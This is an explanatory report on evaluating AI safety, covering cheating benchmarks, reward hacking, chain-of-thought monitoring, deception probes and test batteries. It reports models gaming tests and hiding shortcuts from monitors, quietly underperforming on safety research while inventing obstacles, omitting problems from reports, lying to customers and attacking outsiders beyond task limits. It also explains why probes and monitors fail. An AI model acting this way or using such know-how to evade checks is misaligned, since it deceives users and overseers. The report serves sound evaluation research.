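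Differences of 50 points are good evidence that some models cheat far more than others in situations like these. The small differences are much weaker evidence, because there are only 25 scenarios. A model that cheats in only one scenario averages 0.8% if it cheats in a fifth of its runs there, and 4% if it cheats in all of them. Even a model with a low rate is likely to cheat at least once if it meets enough opportunities. Over 100 independent opportunities like these, the chance is 55% at a rate of 0.8% and 98% at 4.1%. Gray Swan says developers should aim for a rate very close to 0%.

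The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built another test, CheatBench, by planting bait, such as a finished solution, in ten kinds of task. The tasks don't expressly forbid using the bait, so the model has to work out that using it defeats the purpose. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a cheating rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest of all, compared with 39% for the runner-up, Muse Spark 1.3, and 78% for Grok. Opus 5.5's rate is nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's test. Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. A low rate may therefore depend on whether the prompt includes such an instruction.

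Averaging over tasks can hide even more than the choice of test. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports that in September's results, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated on 5% of certain game tasks and 100% of knowledge-work tasks, such as writing reports. Someone who tested it only on games would have called it one of the most honest models available. A model may cheat even when it knows the rules. A Claude Opus model that had failed seven times to design a protein found another agent's designs, wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, and opened the file in its next step.

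Gray Swan treats cheating on small tasks as a sign of larger problems, which would make the cheating rate a marker for misalignment in general. Anthropic research from August 2026, cited by IT之家, gives this some support, as models that learned to cheat in training went on to develop more serious misalignment. But *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which repeated an earlier experiment of this kind with open models, found severe misalignment on some tests and no consistent effect across all of them. A high cheating rate is a reason to look for other problems, but a low rate is weak evidence that there are none.

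A model that resists an attacker's instructions can still be dishonest with customers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest failure rate on Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the worst model. But when the start-up Andon Labs had Argon run a simulated vending-machine business, it invented confirmation emails, lied to suppliers and withheld refunds for faulty goods, according to *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026). In one case it reasoned that a refund would lower its final balance and so its score.

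GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest cheating rate, has a similar flaw. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from its reports on its work.

### Admitted shortcuts

A monitoring program can search a model's written reasoning for plans to cheat, but finding few is reassuring only if the model would have written down its shortcuts. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which this was no longer a safe assumption, because a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

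The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the model used terms related to hacking, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the model's thoughts weren't visible, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

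If the number of shortcuts grew by 26%, as the signs of them did, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model never mentioned rose from 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned at least once fell from 89 to about 80. Anyone tracking the vocabulary would have seen what looked like a large improvement, even though cheating had increased.

A made-up example shows the incentive. Suppose a correct-looking answer earns 1 point, honest work produces one 30% of the time, and a shortcut always does. A grader that reads the reasoning deducts 0.8 points when the model discusses a shortcut. Honest work then earns 0.3 points on average, an admitted shortcut 0.2 and a silent shortcut 1. The penalty makes admitted shortcuts score worse than honest work, but reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns the most, which is taking the shortcut without mentioning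 it. To make honest work score highest, the developer would have to detect shortcuts in the work itself or remove the opportunity to take them.

Likelihood ratios can measure how much the marker weakened. If honest solutions never mention cheating, then an answer that didn't mention it lowered the odds of a shortcut by a factor of about 9 (1 ÷ 0.112) at the start of Google's run, and by a factor of less than 3 at the end.

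OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had similarly found that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught models to hide their intent. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's stated policy is to avoid training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. That removes the direct pressure, but a model's reasoning can stop revealing misbehaviour for other reasons. In the experiment with open models, a common training setting that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour produced models that cheated while their reasoning described an honest attempt.

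Newer models can also change their reasoning on request. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its written reasoning in 60.9% of cases when the reasoning was about a thousand tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. This ability makes a clean record of reasoning less informative, though having it doesn't show that a model uses it to deceive.

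An admission, by contrast, still has much of its value as evidence. If a model writes that it is about to copy the answers and then copies them, that is strong evidence against its safety.

### The same task under another name

In August 2026 some OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was oddly bad at safety research. It added needless preliminary steps, dropped solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project on sabotage by models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to a different model.

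OpenAI published its investigation on 4 November, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes the main experiment. The researchers prepared pairs of coding tasks with identical technical content, changing only the variable and function names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. They used a hidden list of graded items to measure how much of each task the models completed. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety versions and about 16% in the capabilities versions. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

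Looking only for refusals and admissions would have missed most of this gap. The gap was still 5 points after OpenAI removed the runs in which Astra openly refused, and 4.7 points after OpenAI also removed those in which Astra's reasoning recorded a decision to hold back. It shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. This links the poor work to doubt but doesn't prove that doubt caused it, because Astra may have voiced doubts on tasks it would have done badly anyway.

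*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes people who disagree about what the result means. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon thinks the model is merely uncomfortable with jobs such as training other models to get around safeguards. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda answers that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had a strategy to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits that explanation.

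Astra's effort on ordinary coding did not carry over to a technically identical task, and anyone who had used the first to predict the second would have been wrong by roughly 40%. For anyone using behaviour as a marker, that failure matters more than the motive behind it. The finding comes from one model and one family of tasks, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are. But the researchers changed little except the apparent purpose of the work, and real assignments differ in many more ways.

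The gap also grew during reinforcement learning, from almost nothing to 6 points. In certain tests, one of the graders used in that training rated quietly doing less above both openly refusing and completing the task. OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader caused the gap. If it did, the mechanism would resemble Google's, with training favouring the version of the behaviour that the grader scores highest.

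### Automated misalignment scores

An automated audit checks for more kinds of behaviour than a test of one behaviour does. Typically, one model puts the system through many situations, and another rates the transcripts for deception, sabotage and other misconduct. The scores Kaplan published for four Claude models came from such an audit.

Scores from the same audit can support the claim that the larger models behaved somewhat better in these situations, though four models would fall into that exact order by luck one time in 24. Ren and colleagues' question also applies here. A more capable model may be better at working out what an auditor would approve of, so the score could partly measure capability.

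Audit scores can't be turned into a probability of serious harm. Suppose an audit rates transcripts from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. A model that always gets a 3 has a worse average than one that gets a 2 in 99% of cases and a 10 in the rest, although only the second ever did anything terrible. Audits also miss misconduct that their graders don't recognise. OpenAI's misalignment monitors didn't flag most of the sessions in which Astra quietly did poor safety research.

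Astra did well on a similar measure, triggering about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI designed a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when facing a very hard or impossible task. Astra never did so, while Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its released version.

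The UK's AI Security Institute tested for nearly the same fault and got the opposite ranking. According to Financial Express, the institute put the models in simulated cybersecurity exercises and watched for attacks on outsiders. Astra carried out a complete attack on the software supply chain, meaning code that other programs depend on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning before crossing them.

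Astra could therefore score 0% on OpenAI's test and 29.2% on the institute's. Wording accounts for part of the difference, because Astra's rate fell substantially once the institute told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. This helps people who write instructions for Astra, but it is less reassuring for anyone who has to decide whether Astra stays within limits that nobody has spelled out.

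### One failure and many passes

Suppose that 20% of systems are unsafe, and that half of the unsafe ones misbehave in 10% of tests of a certain kind. The other half behave perfectly on such tests and cause trouble only in other situations. Safe systems always pass. A run of passes counts against the first half of the unsafe systems but can't touch the second:

odds that the system is unsafe after n passes = prior odds × (0.5 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.5)

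After 20 passes, the probability that the system is unsafe has fallen from 20% to 12%. After a thousand it is 11%, and more passes on the same kind of test will not lower it noticeably, so reducing it further would take a different kind of test. One failure raises the probability to 100%.

Even in the situations a test covers, passes are weak evidence that the failure rate is very low. A system with no failures in 25 independent trials could have a true failure rate as high as 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

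OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra followed this logic. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing tasks but less reliable at explaining what it had done, and that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services without permission, even when that could be unsafe. The improvement in one behaviour didn't offset the failures in the others, and the company cancelled the release.

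A failure can refute only a claim that it contradicts. The institute's result refutes the claim that Astra always respects the limits of its task, but not the claim that it always respects limits that are written out in full. The tester also has to rule out a broken test or a misread instruction, just as a capability tester has to rule out leaked answers. When a failure is as serious as a complete attack on outsiders, the tester may learn more from checking one transcript closely than from running the same test another thousand times.

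## Can a signal inside a model show that it is deceptive or misaligned?

A model may behave well only in the situations that testers try, and it can take a shortcut without mentioning it in its written reasoning. A signal inside the network might avoid both problems. If a model's answer to a user describes a product as safe while its internal activity represents the product as dangerous, a tester who can read that activity doesn't have to rely on what the model writes. The two main markers researchers have proposed are activity that accompanies deceptive answers and a feature that becomes more active when training makes a model misaligned.

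### How a linear probe works

When a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A *linear probe* turns that list into a single score. To build one for deception, researchers collect honest and deceptive responses and record the activations at one layer while the model processes them. They then look for a set of weights, one for each number in the list, that gives deceptive responses higher scores than honest ones:

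score = (weight₁ × activation₁) + (weight₂ × activation₂) + … + constant

Researchers call the set of weights a *direction*, because it points from the honest responses towards the deceptive ones in the space of possible activations. The simplest way to find it is to subtract the average honest activations from the average deceptive ones. Suppose a tiny model has only two activations. They average 1 and 3 in honest responses, and 3 and 2 in deceptive ones, so the weights are 2 and −1. With a constant of zero, the average honest response scores −1 and the average deceptive response scores 4. A new response with activations of 2.5 and 2 scores 3, so it looks deceptive. Many researchers instead use logistic regression, which chooses the weights that best predict the labels of the training examples.

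The last step is to set a threshold. Researchers usually average the probe's scores over all the tokens in a response, then run the probe on ordinary chat and set the threshold so that 99% of these responses score below it. This gives a false positive rate of 1% on similar chat.

The fitting procedure will use any difference that separates the two groups of examples. If the deceptive examples are more theatrical than the honest ones, a probe that detects only theatrical writing will separate the two groups well.

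### Apollo Research's results

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known test of this method. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models, trained several kinds of probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The training examples were simple, such as factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or to deceive. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, such as when the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

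The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. That gives a likelihood ratio of at least 95, but only when deceptive responses are compared with chat unrelated to deception. The probe gave higher scores to honest text about deception, and it sometimes flagged a model that was honestly confessing to an earlier lie. Its false positive rate would therefore be higher in conversations about fraud or cheating, where accurate monitoring matters most.

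Apollo also gave the transcripts to GPT-4o and asked whether Llama had been deceptive, and this worked about as well as the probe. So the tests didn't show that the probe could find deception that a careful reader would miss. Apollo called probes promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) later found a mistake in how Apollo's published code set the threshold. The code used the scores of individual tokens instead of each response's average score. Correcting this reduced the share of deceptive responses that the probe caught in a roleplaying test from 96% to 73.2%. The corrected threshold must be stricter, so the original one would have flagged more than 1% of ordinary chat. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROC figures, which don't depend on a threshold.

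### Lies of a different kind

Nobody has a collection of lies told by a dangerous AI system to train a probe on, so a probe is useful only if what it learns from available lies carries over to other lies.

An independent replication reproduced Apollo's AUROC figures exactly from Apollo's released scores, then applied the method to five smaller open models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. For each model, it trained a probe on one of Apollo's three datasets (roleplaying, insider trading and deliberate underperformance) and tested the probe on the other two. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the same dataset, but 0.468 on the other two datasets, slightly worse than guessing.

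That average hides large differences, and 11 of the 30 tests across datasets gave an AUROC below 0.5. Probes trained on roleplaying and tested on deliberate underperformance scored between 0.157 and 0.273, so they usually rated deceptive responses as more honest than honest ones. Reversing their scores would have made them fairly good detectors, but nobody could know to do that without labelled examples of the new kind of deception. These results come from small models and may not apply to the 70-billion-parameter model that Apollo tested. The small models also only read responses that the larger model had written, so they weren't deceiving anyone themselves.

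In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues built a broader test, Liars' Bench, which includes lies the model was prompted to tell and lies it was trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues report that Apollo-style probes and another kind of detector had a balanced accuracy close to chance in many of the test's settings.

In July 2026, 19 teams entered a lie-detection contest. It used the Liars' Bench definition of a lie, which is a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says when it isn't under pressure. According to EleutherAI, a research group that took part, the organisers' three baseline probes had average AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.64, while a small language model that only read the conversations scored 0.76. EleutherAI then ran its own probes on a wide range of deception datasets, and every probe did very well on some and worse than chance on at least one.

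The Liars' Bench definition also includes statements that few people would call lies. EleutherAI gives the example of a model that says Ankara is in Turkey, says it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says Ankara is in Luxembourg. Liars' Bench counts this as deception, although the model has misled nobody.

### Prompted and trained lies

A dangerous model wouldn't need a prompt telling it to lie, because training would have given it the tendency. Cooney and colleagues therefore compared prompted lies with trained ones. For prompted lies, they took trivia questions that a model could answer correctly and told it to lie for various reasons. They tested 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. For trained lies, they built 13 model organisms by teaching two Qwen models to hide various behaviours. One assumes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates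 the user's words into French, but denies having any idea of the user's gender.

They tried three detectors that don't use the model's reasoning. The first was an Apollo-style probe. The second, the Did-You-Lie probe, uses the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?". For the third, they asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a statement and looked for a pattern in how strongly it favoured "yes" or "no". The table gives the median results.

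| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes have the same AUROC on trained lies but very different balanced accuracy. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold for an AUROC of 0.75 gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The Did-You-Lie probe came close to that, while the Apollo-style probe was near chance. Much of the Apollo-style probe's failure therefore seems to come from its threshold, which was set on ordinary chat and was wrong for these conversations. Moving the threshold would help, but finding the right value requires examples of those lies.

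The detectors also failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues repeated the test about the user's gender on an ordinary model that was only prompted to keep the secret. The Apollo-style probe and the unrelated questions still performed at chance, so they fail on this kind of secret whether or not the model was trained to keep it. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that training the model to keep the secret caused the probe's decline.

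A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning as well as the answer, still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies. The comparison favours this detector, because Cooney and colleagues had used the reasoning to verify that the organisms were lying and removed examples where it didn't reveal the hidden belief. The detector would find it much harder to catch a model that lies without revealing it in its reasoning.

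More encouragingly, all four detectors tended to be better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between accuracy and capability. But this trend covers only prompted lies, where detection was already fairly good.

### What the detectors learned instead

Fine-tuning a whole model to detect lies gives the detector far more flexibility than a probe. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried this with Google's Gemma 3 models. They asked a model a question neutrally, then asked it again under pressure, for instance by having it play a company spokesperson. If the answer under pressure contradicted the first one, they treated it as a possible lie and had another model check the label. They then trained models on half of the lie types to answer "Did you lie?" about a conversation.

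AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for the lie types used in training but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 for the others, barely better than asking an untrained model. Combining more datasets didn't help. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, as one would expect if the models were learning something simple.

The pattern of successes and failures suggests that the detectors responded to surface features of the settings they were trained on. A detector trained on models that denied being able to produce pictures made of text characters also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose. In both cases the model appeared unable to do something. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on roleplaying. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity between two settings predicted transfer better than their own categories of lies did.

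There are three possible reasons why a detector might learn surface features of a setting instead of deception. First, the model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, a star marked a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and the model chose that option, then gave a plausible explanation that didn't mention the star. The part of the process that wrote the explanation may have had no information about the star's influence. Second, some responses labelled as lies may be reflexes, such as agreeing with a user when the model is unsure. Third, a model that plays a spokesperson may represent different things as true while in that role, in which case the detector learns to spot a change of role.

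Probes can fail in the same way. *Rift* (2026) reports that probes trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, detected lies about another, such as history, almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer. But the lies followed the same template in every subject, so the probes may have learned the template. The experiment is good evidence that a probe can generalise across topics, but it does not show whether the probe would detect lies in another format.

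*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) provides evidence that a probe can miss deception even when the model's activations contain the information needed to detect it. Probes moved to new kinds of deception had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on examples from each test, using a simplified version of the same activations, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The original probes had therefore learned a direction that didn't carry over to the new tests.

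A model may have many directions that distinguish deception from honesty. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found a direction that separated deceptive from honest arguments, removed it from the activations and searched again. They found about 20 in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in some larger models. If different kinds of deception use different directions, a probe can pick one that works perfectly on its training examples but is irrelevant elsewhere. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites work by Natarajan and colleagues that supports this, though they also found that some kinds of deception overlap heavily.

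In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes performed worse on new datasets even with the best layer chosen for each one. AUROC was 0.336 lower than on the original data for a 12-billion-parameter model and 0.425 lower for a 27-billion-parameter model. Training on more varied writing styles made the probes more robust, but the experiment couldn't establish whether they had learned to recognise deception or just more robust cues about the prompt.

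Detectors that only read text use shortcuts too. EleutherAI selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired each with the same reply, in which the model said it didn't know the answer. The reply was a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the others, but the wording was identical. Three language models acting as judges still had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76 at detecting the lies. Whether a judge could answer the question was an even better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.82. The judges apparently used their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew. This works when the two models know similar things, but is likely to fail when the model being judged knows much more than its judge.

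### Deception without a false statement

A *truth probe* tries to detect whether a model represents a statement as false. Even a perfect one would miss deception that uses only true statements. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the example of Mr Bronston, who was asked in court whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered that his company had once had one in Zurich, which was true but concealed his own former account.

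Berger wrote three possible answers to each of 97 questions: an honest one, a lie, and a statement that was misleading but not false. When asked to deceive without lying and given two examples, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading statement 74 times and Llama-3.1-8B chose it 67 times. So even small models can deceive without lying, at least when the options are written for them.

Berger then trained truth probes on about 6,200 true and false statements. One version of the training data presented the statements alone, and another presented them as answers to questions. Berger ran the probes on the prepared answers.

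| Model | Training text | Lies flagged | Misleading statements flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statements alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Questions and answers | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Statements alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Questions and answers | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Statements alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | Questions and answers | 65% | 82% | 19% |

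When a probe trained only on statements flags an answer, that is weak evidence that the answer is misleading. For Gemma, such a probe was only 2.7 times as likely to flag a misleading answer as an honest one. Training on questions and answers raised the ratio to about 12, mostly because the probe flagged fewer honest answers. A plausible reason is that a probe can learn how a statement functions in a conversation only from examples that include the conversation. But the models only read answers that Berger had written, so the results don't cover misleading answers that a model composes itself.

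Berger proposes looking for a model's representation of its listener's beliefs. A probe could then flag any answer that the model represents as likely to give the listener a false belief, even if the answer is true. This would fit the definition of deception better, but nobody has shown that it works. Omissions in long tasks may be the hardest to detect, because an agent that leaves known obstacles out of its report may never write a sentence that a truth probe could flag. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave out such obstacles.

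### The "toxic persona" feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a candidate marker for a kind of misalignment broader than deception. They were studying *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to do one narrow thing badly makes it behave badly in general. They trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in subjects such as car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank.

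To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes the model's activations as a combination of a few features, in this case 64 at a time out of 2.1 million. They ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after the bad training and ranked the features by how much their activity had increased. They then strengthened each of the top 1,000 features in the original model to see whether it caused misaligned answers.

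The feature ranked tenth had the strongest effect. In ordinary text it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. The increase in its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the training subjects they examined.

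Perfect separation is weaker evidence when there are 2.1 million features to choose from, because some could separate the models by chance. Suppose nine models are misaligned and nine are aligned. An irrelevant feature would have about a 1 in 48,620 chance of being more active in every misaligned model than in any aligned one, so about 43 of 2.1 million irrelevant features would separate the two groups perfectly. The experiments that strengthened and suppressed the feature are better evidence, because a feature that matched the labels by luck would be unlikely to change the model's behaviour in the expected direction.

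The models were also closely related. All were versions of GPT-4o, and they came from at most 26 sets of training data: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong advice in each of eight subjects, plus secure and insecure code. The result shows that the feature can detect one kind of damage to one model, but not that it can sort unrelated models into safe and unsafe ones.

Wang and colleagues also report several cases in which the feature and the misalignment test disagree.

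| What GPT-4o was trained on | Misalignment score | Toxic persona feature |
|---|---|---|
| Data containing 5% malicious code or bad health advice | 0% | Clearly raised |
| Cheating on coding tests | 0% | Raised, but less than after bad advice |
| Answers and code written by people | Sometimes high, mainly when the model was also incoherent | Not very active |
| Insecure code, then correct health advice | About 0.5% | Lower, but still above its original level |

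The first two rows could be false positives or early warnings. The misalignment score did eventually rise with more bad data, at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The model that learned to cheat was also more willing to deceive users and remove safety checks, which the main test didn't measure. So in both cases the feature may have indicated misalignment better than the test did. But a tester who saw only the raised feature couldn't tell whether the model was about to become misaligned or never would.

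The third row mostly reflects garbled answers that the grader sometimes counted as malicious, so the feature's low activation may have been accurate. A version of GPT-4o without safety training is a more worrying case. Before further training, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and about half of these were unprompted suggestions of suicide. Training it on harmless human-written data raised the rate, in some cases up to three times the original, while its answers remained coherent. The feature was not very active after training on human-written data, so low activation would be poor evidence that such a model is safe.

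The feature also responds to the content of the prompt. It separated prompts that tell a model to play an unrestricted character from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96. An aligned model given such a prompt could therefore show the feature without becoming misaligned. A fair comparison between models requires testing each on the same neutral prompts.

OpenAI's later study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features that became less active after training on bad advice. Several were related to the character of a helpful assistant, and they too affected behaviour. A model could presumably become misaligned by losing some of these features without gaining much of the toxic persona, and a tester who watched only the toxic persona would miss it.

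### What a moderate signal is good for

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The strong hope, which they consider well out of reach, is that a detector could support a confident claim about what a model believes, such as that there is a less than 5% chance it secretly aims to escape its developer's control. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that a detector could help auditors find problems, even if it only picks up something that often accompanies lying.

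The accuracy figures show how much the strong hope depends on transfer. Suppose a model denies having a secret goal, and a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that it is lying. If a detector that correctly classifies 91% of both lies and honest answers raises no alarm, that chance falls to about 2%. The best detector that didn't read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on GLM-5.1, one of the strongest models in the test of prompted lies. But if the detector catches only 40% of trained lies and flags 10% of honest answers, which gives the Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy of 0.65, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance only to 14%. A tester who doesn't know which error rates apply can't justify claiming that the chance is below 5%.

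The same weak detector is still useful for choosing which responses to review. Among a million responses that include 1,000 lies, it would flag about 100,300, of which 400 would be lies. A random sample of that size would contain about 100 lies. A reviewer with time to check a tenth of the responses would therefore find four times as many lies by starting with the flagged ones, although more than 99% of the flags would be false alarms.

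Probes also need little extra computation, because the model calculates its activations anyway. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes a probe by McKenzie and colleagues that detects high-stakes conversations about as well as language models trained to do the same, with up to a million times less computation. This shows why a developer might run a probe on every response and use a more computationally intensive monitor only on those it flags, although the result is not a test of deception.

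A probe can also detect lies when a model writes out no reasoning for a monitor to read. Llama-3.3-70B doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers. On its prompted lies, the reasoning judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.53, compared with 0.84 for the Apollo-style probe. This advantage could matter more if future models do more of their thinking without writing it down, provided that probes can detect trained lies.

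EleutherAI's entry in the contest used a language model to judge every conversation, and used a probe only when the conversation involved tools and the judge found no factual claim to check. The complete system also asked the suspect model to assess its own conversation as an outside auditor would. Its average AUROC was 0.945, compared with 0.926 for the version that read only text. The gain is small, and it can't all be credited to the probe.

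Even a moderate signal might stop working if developers trained models to avoid triggering it. When Google accidentally penalized written reasoning, shortcuts remained but became harder to see. Penalizing a probe's score could likewise leave shortcuts in place but make them harder to detect in activations. Cooney and colleagues didn't train any of their models to evade the detectors, so their results may be better than a developer would get after penalizing a probe's score.

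## How much does a battery of tests add?

A *battery* is a set of tests that evaluators choose and interpret together to judge one target property or a profile of several. How much a battery adds depends mostly on whether its tests misjudge the same systems. EleutherAI's entry in the lie-detection contest combined several detectors but did only slightly better than the version that used only the text. Other combinations gain far more, and some gain nothing.

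### Three positive results

Take a dangerous skill that 1% of systems have, and three hypothetical tests for it. Each test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, so its likelihood ratio is 8. A pass on one test raises the probability that a system has the skill from 1% to about 7.5%. If the tests err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃

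Three passes then have a combined ratio of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. They turn odds of 1 to 99 into about 5 to 1, a probability of 84%.

The tests are independent, in the sense used here, if passing one doesn't make passing another more likely among systems that have the skill, or among systems that lack it. Results across all systems will still agree, because all three tests respond to the same skill. Agreement is harmful when the tests misclassify the same systems.

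At the opposite extreme, the three tests might be the same questions in a different order. A system that passes one by mistake would pass them all, so three passes give the same evidence as one, and the probability stays at 7.5%.

Real batteries fall somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of the systems without the skill have seen leaked answers to all three tests and always pass. Each test's overall false positive rate is still 10%, so nobody who checked the tests one at a time would notice a problem. The other 95% of these systems produce the remaining false positives, at a rate of (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3% per test. The share of systems without the skill that pass all three is therefore:

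0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.050

If the tests still miss independently, 0.8³, or 51%, of the systems with the skill pass all three. Dividing 51% by 5% gives a likelihood ratio of about 10, so a system that passes all three has about a 9% probability of having the skill. That is less than two percentage points higher than one test could give.

In this example, a third pass slightly lowers the probability that the system has the skill, from 11% to 9%. After two passes, the leak is already the most likely explanation, and it makes another pass certain, whereas a system with the skill passes only 80% of the time. Two passes and a failure are much better evidence of the skill, because the failure rules out the leak. They have a likelihood ratio of about 51 and raise the probability to 34%. An evaluator who only counted passes would wrongly rank the system with three passes above the one with two.

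Whether errors are independent matters more than how many tests there are. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because at least 5% of the systems without the skill will pass any number of them, so the ratio for a perfect record can never exceed 20. Even if the leak had reached only one in 250 of the systems without the skill, three passes would mean a probability of about 51% that a system has the skill, instead of 84%.

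### Rules for combining results

Evaluators must also decide what pattern of results counts as a positive. The table shows three such rules applied to the same tests, first with independent errors and then with the leak.

| Rule for flagging a system | Systems with the skill flagged | Systems without it flagged, independent errors | Systems without it flagged, with the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all three tests | 51% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
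| Passes at least two | 90% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Passes at least one | 99% | 27% | 19% |

If the tests' errors are independent, requiring a pass on all three is best for ruling the skill in, and requiring only one pass is best for ruling it out. Failing all three tests divides a system's odds of having the skill by about 91. Requiring two passes is a compromise, with a likelihood ratio of 32 for a system that meets the rule.

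The leak especially weakens the strict rule. With the leak, requiring three passes instead of two removes hardly any false alarms and misses four more systems in ten. The loosest rule produces fewer false alarms than it would without the leak, because they tend to occur on the same systems. So an evaluator can't choose a sensible rule knowing only each test's sensitivity and false positive rate.

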